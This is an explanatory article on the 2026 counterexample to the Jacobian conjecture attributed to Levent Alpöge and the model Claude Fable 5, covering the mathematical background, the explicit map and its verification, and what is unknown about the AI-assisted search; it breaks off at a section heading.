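# How Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 found the Jacobian counterexample

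## What is the Jacobian conjecture, and what was known about possible counterexamples?

The Jacobian conjecture is a claim in algebraic geometry about polynomial maps, which take n numbers to n numbers, with each output a polynomial in the inputs. The conjecture is that any such map whose derivatives meet one simple condition has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general case in 1939. The general case stayed open until 19 July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three variables and credited the AI model Claude Fable 5 with the work. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-variable case is still open, and the one-variable case is trivially true.

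It is less clear how Alpöge and the model found the map. Any guess has to start from what mathematicians already knew about where a counterexample could be.

### The statement

The map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has an inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) and is also a polynomial map. The Jacobian matrix of a map is the table of its partial derivatives, and the determinant of this matrix, called the Jacobian determinant, measures how the map scales volume near a point. Here the rows of the matrix are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 at every point, and the map bends the plane without changing any areas.

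At any point where the Jacobian determinant is nonzero, the map is locally invertible by the inverse function theorem, meaning that it sends a small region around the point one-to-one onto a small region around its image. Global invertibility is stronger because it requires that no two inputs, however far apart, share an output and that every point is an output.

Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant. This is the converse of the Jacobian conjecture, and it is easy to prove. Wright derives it from the chain rule in *On the Jacobian Conjecture* (1981). If a polynomial map F has a polynomial inverse G, their Jacobian matrices multiply to the identity matrix, so their determinants multiply to 1. Both determinants are polynomials, and two polynomials can only have the product 1 if both are constants.

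The Jacobian conjecture is the converse, that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. The standard name for maps with such a determinant is "Keller maps" (van den Essen, 2026, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*), so the conjecture is that all Keller maps are invertible.

Mathematicians usually study the conjecture over the complex numbers, where every nonconstant polynomial is zero somewhere. A Jacobian determinant that is never zero must therefore be constant. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, uses this fact to restate the conjecture as the claim that a polynomial map is globally invertible if it is locally invertible everywhere.

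### Why polynomials make the question hard

That implication is false for functions in general. The map of the real plane that sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has Jacobian determinant e²ˣ, which is never zero, so the map is locally invertible at every point. But adding 2π to y doesn't change the output, so every point the map reaches has infinitely many inputs.

A constant Jacobian determinant does not guarantee that a map is one-to-one either. In two complex variables, the map that sends (x, y) to (eˣ, y·e⁻ˣ) has determinant 1 everywhere, but it takes the same value again when x increases by 2πi.

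Both examples rely on a periodic function, and nonconstant polynomials are never periodic. The fibre of an output is the set of inputs that a map sends to it, and every fibre of a Keller map is finite. If a polynomial map from complex space to itself never sends two points to the same output, then by a known theorem it reaches every point and has a polynomial inverse. So a counterexample must send at least two points to the same output while being one-to-one near each of them.

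As an output moves, the inputs that map to it move too. Two inputs can't merge, because the map is one-to-one near every point, so the number of inputs can change only if one of them goes to infinity while the output approaches a finite value. If that never happened, the map would be what topologists call a covering of complex n-space. That space has no holes for a covering to wind around, so the covering would have a single sheet and the map would be one-to-one. Wright proves an algebraic version of this. Every counterexample therefore loses inputs at infinity, where calculus gives very little control because it works near a point.

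In 1994 Sergey Pinchuk constructed a polynomial map of the real plane, with components of degree 10 and 25, that is not one-to-one even though its Jacobian determinant is never zero. The example did not disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which requires the determinant to be a nonzero constant. Pinchuk's determinant varies, which is possible because a polynomial over the real numbers can avoid zero without being constant.

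### From Kraus to 2026

Mathematicians long thought that Keller was the first to pose the conjecture. Rodríguez Díaz (2025), in *On the origin of the Jacobian conjecture*, reports finding an 1884 paper by Kraus by searching a database of mathematical reviews for the old German word for Jacobian determinants. Kraus's paper states the two-variable conjecture as its main result and offers a proof.

Kraus's proof is wrong in how it handles infinity. Kraus fixed the value of the first polynomial, which gives a curve, and treated the coordinate x on that curve as a many-valued function of the second polynomial. If the values of x never swap places as the second polynomial varies, there is only one value, and the map is invertible. The argument works where x stays finite, because the nonzero determinant and the inverse function theorem rule out swapping. Where x goes to infinity, Kraus changed variables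 to differentiate at infinity, but relied on a derivative that does not exist there. According to Rodríguez Díaz, controlling the behaviour at infinity is still the main obstacle for geometric approaches.

Keller posed the question in 1939 for polynomials with integer coefficients. Shreeram Abhyankar later publicised it widely as a hard problem that anyone with a little calculus could understand, and in 1998 Stephen Smale put it at number 16 on a list of problems for the next century. The conjecture attracted many false proofs. Wright noted in 1981 that several had already appeared in print, all of them for two complex variables.

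Not all specialists expected the conjecture to be true. In 1997 Arno van den Essen suggested that it might hold in two variables and fail in more. Tzuong-Tsieng Moh made the same guess in 1998, as did Edward Formanek in 2011. Formanek thought there was strong evidence for the two-variable case and almost none for the general one. Part of that evidence came from Moh, who in 1983 had ruled out two-variable counterexamples of degree up to 100 with the help of a computer. Thuy Nguyen raised that bound to 104 in 2025. The counterexample that was eventually found has more than two variables, as these experts had thought one might, though none of them had a candidate.

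### Theorems that narrowed the search

The simplest restriction on a counterexample is its degree, since Stuart Wang proved in 1980 that the conjecture holds whenever every component has degree at most 2. Wright gives a short proof by S. Oda, which starts with a quadratic map that sends two different points a and b to the same output. Along the straight line from a to b, each component is a quadratic function of one variable with equal values at the two ends. Such a function has slope zero at the midpoint, so the whole map has derivative zero there in the direction from a to b. This forces the Jacobian determinant to be zero at the midpoint, which is impossible for a Keller map. The argument fails for cubics because a cubic with equal values at two points can have slope zero somewhere other than the midpoint, and the place can differ between components.

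Keller also proved in 1939 that a birational map with constant nonzero Jacobian determinant has a polynomial inverse. A map is birational if a typical output comes from exactly one input and a formula built from ratios of polynomials recovers that input. The proof is roughly as follows. If a birational Keller map missed some points, it would miss the entire zero set of some nonconstant polynomial g. Applying g to the map's outputs would then give a polynomial with no zeros, which must be constant. This is impossible because the output coordinates satisfy no polynomial relation. A counterexample must therefore have at least two inputs for a typical output.

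The most useful theorem for what follows is L. Andrew Campbell's 1973 result that no complex counterexample has a Galois field extension. The fractions that can be built from the input variables form a field, which is an extension of the field of fractions that can be built from the map's outputs. The degree of this extension is the number of inputs that map to a typical output. The extension is Galois if rational formulas, which use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, can produce all of those inputs from any one of them. Michael Razar published a general proof of the theorem in 1979, and Wright gave a purely algebraic one that covers every field of characteristic zero.

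The proof uses the symmetry between the inputs. It first adds back the points that the map loses at infinity, where sheets of the map might join, as the sheets of a square root join at zero. But at least one sheet over the same outputs always consists of ordinary points, where the Keller condition rules out joining. In the Galois case, a symmetry carries that sheet to each of the others, so none of them can join either, and the map is again a covering with one sheet.

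This disposes of every map for which a typical output has two inputs. Call them p and q. The sum of their first coordinates does not depend on which of the two comes first, so it is a rational function of the output, and the output is itself a polynomial in the coordinates of p. Subtract the first coordinate of p from that sum and the result is the first coordinate of q. The same works for the other coordinates. So a rational formula always leads from p to q, every two-to-one map is Galois, and no two-to-one polynomial map can be a counterexample. (The word "polynomial" matters, since Anatoli Vitushkin built a two-to-one example with constant Jacobian determinant out of rational functions.)

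This argument does not work in general for three-to-one maps. Given one input, rational formulas still give the sum and product of the other two, coordinate by coordinate, but separating them means solving a quadratic equation. That generally requires a square root, which is not a rational formula. Some three-to-one maps are Galois anyway. For the one-variable map x³, for example, multiplying an input by the complex cube roots of 1 gives the other inputs. Three-to-one maps that are not Galois, including Alpöge's, are the first case the theorem does not cover.

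Possible counterexamples in two variables are more restricted, and earlier results had already ruled out the simplest candidates. S. Yu. Orevkov proved in 1987 that a three-to-one polynomial map of the complex plane can't have a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant, so a two-variable counterexample would have to send at least four inputs to a typical output. A 1955 theorem of Arne Magnus, which van den Essen cites, also excludes every two-variable counterexample in which one component has prime degree.

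### Trading degree for variables

Wang's theorem covers degree 2. Bass, Connell and Wright (1982), in *The Jacobian conjecture*, showed that proving the conjecture for certain cubic maps, in every number of variables, would prove it for all degrees. In these maps, each output is the matching input plus a polynomial whose terms all have degree 3. Ossowski (1998), in *On the Formal Inverse of Polynomial Endomorphisms*, credits the same reduction to Yagzhev as well.

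The device for lowering the degree is elementary. Suppose the first output of a map contains a product PQ of high degree, so that it equals A + PQ. Add two new variables u and v, which the map at first leaves alone. Now replace u by u + P and v by v + Q, and subtract the product of these two new outputs from the first output. What remains there is

A − uv − uQ − vP.

The product PQ is gone, and the new terms have degrees only one higher than those of P and Q. Each step is invertible and has Jacobian determinant 1, so the new map is a Keller map exactly when the old one was, and is invertible exactly when the old one was. We can repeat this while any product of degree 4 or more remains, splitting it into two factors of degree at least 2. Splitting a product of degree 3 does not lower the degree, because one factor has degree 2 and multiplying it by a new variable gives degree 3 again. Reaching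 the special form takes further work.

In 1983, Ludwik Drużkowski further showed that it is enough to consider maps in which each added cubic polynomial is the cube of a single linear expression. A square table of numbers fully describes such a map.

The reductions simplified the problem for anyone trying to prove the conjecture, but they had a drawback for anyone seeking a counterexample, because they put no useful limit on the number of variables. A map of the Bass–Connell–Wright form has 30 free coefficients in three variables and 2,200 in ten. The alternative was to stay in three variables and accept a higher degree, as in Alpöge's map, which has degree seven. In 1983, Edwin Connell and Lou van den Dries also showed that if the conjecture is false, it has a counterexample with integer coefficients and Jacobian determinant 1. Anyone searching for a counterexample could therefore consider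 only integer coefficients, but still wouldn't know how many variables to allow.

### Alpöge, Mathew and Claude Fable 5

Alpöge's background is in number theory. Alpöge's curriculum vitae, which runs to 2025, lists a Princeton doctorate in 2020 under Manjul Bhargava, a junior fellowship at Harvard from 2021 to 2025, and papers mostly on whole-number and rational solutions of equations. None of the listed titles concerns the Jacobian conjecture. By July 2026 Alpöge was working at Anthropic, according to Cook's blog post on the counterexample, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*.

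Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem. The two have known of each other since they were students at Harvard, where they shared the Mumford Prize for the most outstanding mathematics student.

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model made by Anthropic. Such models are programs trained on very large amounts of text, and they respond in writing to written requests. According to van den Essen, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, forty days before Alpöge posted the map.

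## What did Alpöge post, and how was it checked?

Alpöge announced the counterexample in a single post on X on Sunday 19 July 2026. It was already 20 July in Europe, so both dates appear in published accounts.

The post was casual, and its opening words became the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, an article by Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the start of the post, which thanks Mathew and Claude Fable 5 and then gives the formula. The post also gives the determinant and three points that the map sends to the same output. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* gives the counterexample's length as 216 characters, and the three polynomials alone take fewer than 100.

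Alpöge attached no paper or account of the method. Readers could still check the result, because a counterexample to this conjecture needs only two properties, and the formula is enough to test both.

### The map

Alpöge's map F takes three numbers (x, y, z) to three outputs:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

These polynomials have 16 terms in total when multiplied out. Every coefficient is an integer, and the largest is 12. The three outputs have degrees 7, 6 and 4.

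To disprove the conjecture, F must be a Keller map with no polynomial inverse. It is easier to check that F has no such inverse than to check that its Jacobian determinant is constant.

### Three inputs with one output

The first of the three points is (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains x or y vanishes there, leaving F₁ = z and F₂ = F₃ = 0, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).

At the second point, (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The outputs are:

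- F₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Neither xy nor y² changes, so F₁ is still −1/4. The other two outputs change sign, which leaves them at 0: F₂ = 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 and F₃ = −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0. The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0).

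Any two of these points are enough, because no inverse, polynomial or not, could send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both of them.

No other input has this output, as Long (2026), in *An Explicit Counterexample to the Rank-Two Poisson Conjecture*, proves. The argument is short:

- If x = 0, then F₂ is just y, so y must be 0. F₁ is then z, which gives the first point.
- If x is not 0, then F₃ = 0 requires x²z = 2 − 3xy. Substituting this into x times F₂ cancels most of the terms and leaves 4(1 + xy) + 2. For this to be zero, xy must be −3/2, and then x²z is 13/2. With these values F₁ equals −1/(4x²), which is −1/4 only when x is 1 or −1.

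The same calculation gives infinitely many other collisions. For any nonzero number t, the inputs

(0, 0, −1/(4t²)), (t, −3/(2t), 13/(2t²)) and (−t, 3/(2t), 13/(2t²))

all go to (−1/(4t²), 0, 0). As t grows, this output approaches (0, 0, 0), while the second and third inputs go off to infinity. The output (0, 0, 0) itself has only one input. So the loss of inputs at infinity, which every counterexample must show, is visible here in explicit numbers.

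The factorization F₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z) also shows that F has no polynomial inverse, without the need to find any points. If F had a polynomial inverse, substituting it into F₃ would give a single variable, which is never a product of two nonconstant polynomials. But neither factor of F₃ is constant, and an invertible substitution can't make either one constant. Long uses a version of this argument for a related map in four variables.

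### The determinant

At the origin, only the terms of degree one contribute to the derivatives. These are z in F₁, y in F₂ and 2x in F₃, so the Jacobian matrix has the rows

(0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0).

Its determinant is 1 × (0 × 0 − 1 × 2) = −2.

At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the matrix looks very different. Its rows are

(−9/16, −3/8, −1/8), (3/8, 25/4, 3/4), (−17/2, −3, −1).

Expanding along the first row gives 9/4 + 9/4 − 13/2, which is −2 again.

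Agreement at two points doesn't prove that the determinant is constant. A computer algebra system can prove it by treating x, y and z as symbols. It computes the nine partial derivatives, expands the determinant and collects like terms. Given the degrees of the outputs, terms of degree up to 14 could appear, but all cancel except the constant −2. The arithmetic is exact, so there is no rounding error.

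Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* checks the counterexample in three lines of Mathematica, which define the map, compare its values at two of the colliding points, and compare the determinant with −2. Tao calls the verification "extremely quick", though it doesn't explain why so many terms cancel. Long also proves that the determinant is constant, using a change of variables that shortens the algebra, and a reader can follow the proof on paper.

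### Which cases the map settles

The coefficients are integers and the three points are rational, so F is a counterexample over the rational, real and complex numbers. Over the reals, F goes further than Pinchuk's map because its determinant is constant, while the determinant of Pinchuk's map varied.

Adding a variable w that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in four variables, with (x, y, z, w) going to (F₁, F₂, F₃, w). The Jacobian matrix gains one row and one column, which have a 1 where they meet and zeros elsewhere, so the determinant is still −2. The three points still share an output when each is given the extra coordinate w = 0. Repeating the step gives a counterexample in every higher dimension.

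Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructs other counterexamples in four and five variables that polynomial changes of coordinates can't turn into padded copies of Alpöge's. Gao also obtains counterexamples, in every dimension above two, in which the number of inputs that give a typical output can be made as large as one likes.

None of this settles the two-variable case. Padding only adds variables, and there is no general way to remove one while keeping both the constant determinant and the collision. By Orevkov's theorem, a two-variable counterexample couldn't be three-to-one like F. It would also have to be much more complicated than F, which has degree 7. *The generalized Dixmier conjecture and the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture* (Kanel-Belov and Fedorov, 2026) cites a theorem of Guccione, Guccione, Horruitiner and Valqui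 that excludes two-variable counterexamples of degree below 108, a stronger bound than Nguyen's 104.

The Dixmier conjecture makes a claim similar to the Jacobian conjecture about algebras of differential operators in n variables. Alpöge's map also disproves it for every n above two, and Kanel-Belov and Fedorov know of no announced counterexample for n = 2. The Poisson conjecture makes the corresponding claim about polynomial maps that preserve the structure of classical mechanics on n pairs of variables. Alpöge's map disproves it for every n above two, and Long's four-variable map disproves it for n = 2.

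### The checks, in order

The first checks came within hours. At 06:37 Central European Summer Time on 20 July, the science-fiction writer Greg Egan (2026) reposted the formula, the determinant and the three points. He wrote that there was no doubt about the example because it was easy to check.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, works on Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step of a proof. He told Fortune that someone had already checked the counterexample in Lean by the time he woke up on Monday morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Roytburg doesn't say whose proof this was. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, cite two public repositories from July 2026, one by D. Cureton with a Lean proof and one by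 A. Harrison with a Lean certificate, and say that both appeared on the day of the announcement.

At 12:57 UTC the mathematical physicist John Baez (2026) explained how to run the check on a computer and added, "A bunch of us have done it by now." Long also mentions a research note from Ulam that independently verifies the determinant and the collision.

Some readers gave the formula to language models instead, with mixed results. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, several people reported that their models confirmed the map, often after checking it repeatedly. Two others said that GLM 5.2 rejected the counterexample. Qwen 3.6 27B accepted the map for one reader, but for another it answered that the determinant wasn't constant. In one quoted reply, a model had both facts it needed and still concluded that the formula must contain a typo, because the conjecture was an open problem. These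 are anecdotes from anonymous users, but they suggest that a chatbot's verdict was weaker evidence than a few lines of exact algebra. As one commenter pointed out, anyone who has taken multivariable calculus can do the check without a model.

The most detailed published check, by Ramos and colleagues, is an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection of proofs for Isabelle. Like Lean, Isabelle is a program that checks proofs line by line. The entry's web page is dated 20 July and the accompanying document 21 July.

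The entry defines polynomials as formal expressions built from constants and variables by addition, multiplication and powers, and gives rules for differentiating them. It first proves that these rules give the ordinary partial derivatives over the complex numbers. This matters because an error in the rules could make the determinant appear constant when it isn't.

It then proves the following:

- The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 at every point.
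- The three points are distinct, and F sends all of them to (−1/4, 0, 0).
- F has no polynomial inverse. The entry defines an inverse as a second polynomial map that undoes the first in either order, and shows that any map with such an inverse must be one-to-one.
- Multiplying F₁ by −1/2 makes the determinant exactly 1, and the three points still share an output, now (1/8, 0, 0). This covers the common version of the conjecture that asks for determinant 1.
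- Adding unchanged variables leaves the determinant as it was and preserves the collision, which gives a counterexample in every dimension above three.

The proofs apply over any field of characteristic zero, such as the rational, real or complex numbers. They don't cover the two-variable case. They also don't show that the three points are the only inputs with that output. The disproof doesn't need this, and Long proves it separately.

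Formal verification removed less doubt here than it can for a long proof, since the arithmetic fits on a page and many people had already done it. The Isabelle entry is more useful as a precise record of what the counterexample establishes, with every definition written out. Ramos and colleagues used AI assistance to build the proofs, but this doesn't make them less trustworthy, because Isabelle checks each step the same way regardless of who or what wrote it.

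## What did Alpöge ask Claude Fable 5 to do?

Alpöge has not published the request, so its wording is unknown. His post of 19 July shows only that Mathew had asked about the conjecture, that Claude Fable 5 was working during that day's World Cup final, and that Alpöge had a counterexample by the end of the day. As of early December 2026, neither Alpöge nor Mathew nor Anthropic had published an account of how the model found the counterexample.

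### From Mathew's question to the post

Nearly everything known about the run comes from two thank-yous in Alpöge's post. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes him thanking Mathew, a close friend, "for asking about it". He also thanked Fable, which he called his other close friend, for working during the World Cup final.

Smithsonian Magazine and Roytburg both say that Mathew, who works at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem. That may be right, but the post's phrase, "asking about it", is less definite. Mathew could have asked what was known about the conjecture, or whether anyone had tried a model on it, and Alpöge could have decided alone to give it to Claude. The post also doesn't say when Mathew asked.

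Roytburg interviewed Mathew for Fortune within two days of the post. Mathew's published remarks are about the result, not the question that led to it. He said that anyone can check that the map is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". This is some evidence that Alpöge had not explained the map to him by then, but it is weak, because Roytburg presents the remark as a general point about AI and pure mathematics, and Mathew may have known more than he wanted to tell a reporter.

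The reference to the World Cup final shows one time when the model was working, but not when it started or finished. The Next Web seems to be wrong in reporting that Alpöge posted the result while Spain and Argentina were still playing. Every post on X has an ID number that encodes when it was created, and the ID of Alpöge's post corresponds to 02:19 UTC on 20 July, or 10:19 p.m. on 19 July in New York. The match took place that afternoon, US time, so it had ended some hours before he posted.

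Nobody has said what happened in those hours. The model may have gone on working, or it may have finished early and left Alpöge to check the map. Roytburg writes that the model resolved the problem during the match, but Alpöge wrote only that it was working then. His line also reads like a joke about a friend who had to work while everyone else watched football, so I wouldn't rely on it much for the timing.

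### What Alpöge has said since

Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment in July. In September, he wrote on X that three mathematicians with an earlier line of work on the problem also deserved credit, to the extent that their work was a plausible route to the counterexample. His statement does not establish whether the model took that route.

In November Alpöge was in the news again for using Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Scientific American published a profile of him that month. 听雨 (2026) retells much of the profile in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. According to 听雨, Alpöge declined press interviews, so the magazine spoke to dozens of people who know him, including friends, former teachers and collaborators. 听雨 mentions the Jacobian post and its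 opening words but reports nothing new about the run behind it.

### What is not public

The missing information covers almost everything a reader would need to reconstruct the run:

- The prompt, meaning the text with which Alpöge set the model to work. It could have been one sentence or many pages of background. There may also have been a long conversation with many prompts.
- Whether Alpöge asked for a proof, a counterexample, or whichever the model could find. A request for a counterexample would have told the model to treat the conjecture as false. After a request for a proof, the model would have had to change direction by itself.
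- Any hints. Someone who knew the published theorems could have told the model to work in three variables and to ignore two-to-one maps, which can't be counterexamples. The model could also have known this from its training data, without a hint.
- The number of runs, and the number of agents. An agent is a copy of the model that works through a task in many steps, and a user can set many of them to work at once. The post mentions a single "friend", but that could be a name for any number of copies.
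- Earlier failures. Alpöge may have tried the problem before 19 July, with Claude Fable 5 or with an older model.
- The running time and the amount of computing. Part of the work overlapped with a football match, and nothing else about its length is known.
- The tools. A model that can run a computer algebra system can compute the determinant of a candidate map exactly in moments, while a model without one has to do the algebra in writing. It is also unclear whether the model could search the web or read papers.
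- The version of the model. Anthropic's employees can also use internal versions. If Alpöge used the public one, the whole effort fits into the forty days between its release and the post. Work with an internal version could have started earlier.
- The model's output. It may have returned the bare formula or a derivation with it. Readers have seen neither the answer nor the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers.
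- The checks before posting. Either Alpöge or the model could have picked the three points that share an output, and either could have confirmed that the determinant is constant.

A full transcript of the prompts, replies and tool use would settle most of these points. Alpöge hasn't said whether he kept one. Later runs by other people show what a model can do with a given prompt, but they can't supply the missing details because they used different prompts and settings from Alpöge's.

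### How Alpöge usually works with Claude

There is more information about how Alpöge generally works. People who know him described it to Scientific American, and 听雨 retold that profile in Chinese, so 听雨's account is indirect.

Alpöge became interested in AI after using OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and joined Anthropic in the summer of 2024. The job gave him access to internal versions of Claude, and he kept trying them on hard mathematical problems. According to 听雨, some came from number theory, his own field, and others from fellow mathematicians.

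Once Alpöge has picked a problem, he devotes a large number of tokens to it. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number roughly measures how much computing a task uses. He has a group of internal Claude agents work in directions he chooses. If they make progress, he sends the results to a few outside experts he trusts and uses their comments to decide what the agents should do next.

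Alpöge acts somewhat like a go-between and doesn't need to understand every subject in depth. 听雨 notes that the problems cover more areas than any one mathematician could study properly. The agents sometimes return thousands of pages of calculation, or text that even specialists can't follow, and Alpöge then has another language model reword it into mathematics that colleagues can read and discuss. 听雨 reports that Alpöge calls this process "AI psychosis".

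All of this describes Alpöge's habits, not the July run itself. Mathew's question fits the pattern of problems that come from colleagues, but the post doesn't confirm any other part of the pattern. Alpöge might have had dozens of internal agents working on the conjecture for a month, or he might have typed a question into the public version of Claude Fable 5 before the match and come back to an answer. His habits are some evidence for the first possibility, but they can't rule out the second, particularly since a person with easy access to a strong model would naturally make a quick attempt at a friend's question.

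Some of the habits would also have been less useful here. Outside experts help when a long argument may contain a mistake, but a few lines of computer algebra are enough to confirm that this map is a counterexample. For the same reason, Alpöge didn't need a second model to make the result readable, although the reasoning that led to it may have been as hard to follow as the output 听雨 describes.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best-documented case of Alpöge working with Claude, because he published a written statement alongside the proof. The statement includes a rough timeline that Claude compiled by searching the project's records. Its twenty entries run from 6 October to 16 November 2026, and eight are dated 15 November. Each names a mathematical step, so a specialist can see roughly when each idea came.

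As 听雨 summarises the statement, Alpöge set the overall direction and Claude carried it out, though Claude also contributed ideas. The two began with a simplified version of the problem, then looked for places where the same ideas might work for whole numbers. One idea came from the Soviet mathematician Stepanov, whose method for a related problem depends on how completely a function vanishes at a point. His way of making functions vanish more completely did not carry over to whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude tried repeating a different operation many times. Claude proposed repeating it about √X times for a weighted sum of length X. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make colleagues jump out of their chairs, and that he had had dozens of such moments. By his own account, Claude was far ahead of him near the end, and he published only computer-checked code partly because he had not yet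 mastered all the mathematics in the argument.

In the work Alpöge has described, he chose the direction, Claude Fable 5 supplied at least one decisive idea, and their shares of the work changed over six weeks.

This division of labour may not have applied in July. Alpöge had wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis since childhood and, as a student, had planned to spend years learning the mathematics that a solution might need, so he could give Claude a great deal of direction. There is no sign that he had prepared similarly for the Jacobian conjecture. None of the papers listed on his curriculum vitae is about it, and he credits a friend with raising it. He may therefore have given the model less guidance in July, or he may have got guidance from someone who knew the subject better. Mathew is an obvious candidate, though neither he nor Alpöge has said so.

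The November statement also shows that Alpöge doesn't always decide alone what to publish and when. He wrote that he had messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he was allowed to release the Riemann proof, and that Amodei had asked him to wait until the company's shares had started trading. It is not known whether Alpöge needed permission for the July post or would need it to release a transcript.

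### Accounts that claim to know more

Several descriptions of the run are much more confident than this evidence allows. Only Alpöge, someone at Anthropic with access to the records, or perhaps Mathew could give a reliable account of it. None of the descriptions below cites any of them for its claims about the process.

Alpöge's post doesn't support either part of the circulating claim that the model found the map autonomously and through an "extended computational search". The phrase "Working during the World Cup final" could describe a program that runs through thousands of polynomials, or equally a model that reasons its way to a construction and tests a handful of formulas. It also leaves open how much Alpöge told the model before the match and how often he stepped in while it ran.

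The blog post *the tool is not the author* takes the opposite view. It argues that press coverage wrongly put the language model at the centre, and says that Alpöge steered the model through many candidate polynomials. It begins its case with Alpöge's prizes at Harvard, scholarship to Cambridge, Princeton doctorate, and job at Anthropic, which began before the search. These facts make it plausible that Alpöge could have steered the model well, but they aren't evidence that he did. The post also assumes that there was a search.

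Roytburg's article has a milder version of the same idea. She writes that Alpöge is no hobbyist and has spent a decade using algorithms "to calculate exactly this kind of problem". She names no source, and the claim doesn't match his listed papers, which are mostly in number theory. Deciding whether a polynomial map has an inverse is a different kind of problem. A reader who believed her would think Alpöge was a specialist who already knew where to look.

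Some anonymous readers online went further and suspected a publicity stunt in which the AI had done little or nothing. Their main evidence was that Anthropic had not released the session. But that is equally consistent with the model having done all the work, and the theory requires that someone solved a famous problem and then gave the AI the credit. Other readers suggested, more modestly, that Alpöge and Mathew, who are capable mathematicians, may have given the model useful ideas, and that Anthropic has an interest in playing this down. That is quite possible, and I see nothing in the public record that counts strongly for or against it.

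Even ordinary news reports credit the work differently. Roytburg writes in the opening sentence that an AI model resolved the problem, while The Week writes that a mathematician disproved it with the model's help. Smithsonian Magazine calls the result an "A.I.-assisted disproof", and The Next Web credits Alpöge and the model jointly. All four reports rely on the same short post by Alpöge for what the model did, so the differences don't come from different information about the run. Alpöge wrote in the post that the model had been working, but didn't say what instructions it had been given.

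## Why does the map work?

Alpöge's post gave no reason for the determinant to be constant, but readers found one within a day. Their explanation uses a cubic equation in one unknown. Each output of F determines a cubic, and each input with that output corresponds to one root of the cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, so a typical output comes from three inputs.

Mathematicians worked this out from the finished formula. It is a separate question whether Claude Fable 5 reasoned this way.

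### The cubic

Write (a, b, c) for the output F(x, y, z), and let u = 1 + xy. Then 4 + 3xy equals 1 + 3u, and the three formulas become:

a = u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)

b = y + 3x(u²z + y²(1 + 3u))

c = x(5 − 3u) − x³z

The long bracket in the second line equals a/u. So if u is not zero and T = x/u, the second line becomes b = y + 3aT.

Now multiply a by T³. Because xy = u − 1, this gives

aT³ = x³z + x(u − 1)²(1 + 3u)/u² = x³z + x(3u − 5) + x(u + 1)/u².

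The first two terms on the right add up to −c. Also, yT² = x(u − 1)/u². Adding the two equations gives aT³ + yT² = 2T − c, and replacing y by b − 3aT turns this into

2aT³ − bT² + 2T − c = 0.

We call the left side p(T). Its coefficients depend only on the output, except for the 2 in front of T, which is the same for every output.

The derivative is p′(T) = 6aT² − 2bT + 2, and substituting b = y + 3aT reduces it to 2 − 2yT. Since yT = (u − 1)/u, this equals 2/u, which is never zero. T is therefore always a simple root, meaning that no other root coincides with it.

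### From a root back to an input

The steps also run backwards. Given a, b, c and a simple root T, the input is:

- y = b − 3aT
- u = 2/p′(T)
- x = uT
- z = (a − y²u(1 + 3u))/u³

The formula p′(T) = 2 − 2yT gives 1/u = 1 − yT, so these numbers satisfy xy = u − 1, as required. The earlier calculation then shows that the map sends them to a, b and c.

The remaining inputs have u = 0, so x/u is undefined. For these inputs, xy = −1, and a = 0 because both of its terms have a factor of u. The cubic loses its leading term and becomes −bT² + 2T − c. Algebraists treat this as a cubic with one root at infinity, which is a simple root as long as b isn't zero. Here b = −2y, which can't be zero when xy = −1. We can again recover the input from the output, using y = −b/2, x = 2/b and z = (5x − c)/x³. For example, the output (0, 2, 0) gives the roots 0, 1 and infinity, and the root at infinity corresponds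 to the input (1, −1, 5).

An input of F is therefore the same as a cubic of this form with one simple root marked, where infinity is allowed as a root. Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui (2026) give this description in *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps*, in terms of the reciprocal root u/x, and use it to count the inputs for each output. An output has three inputs if its cubic has three different roots, one if exactly two coincide, and none if all three coincide.

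### The three posted points

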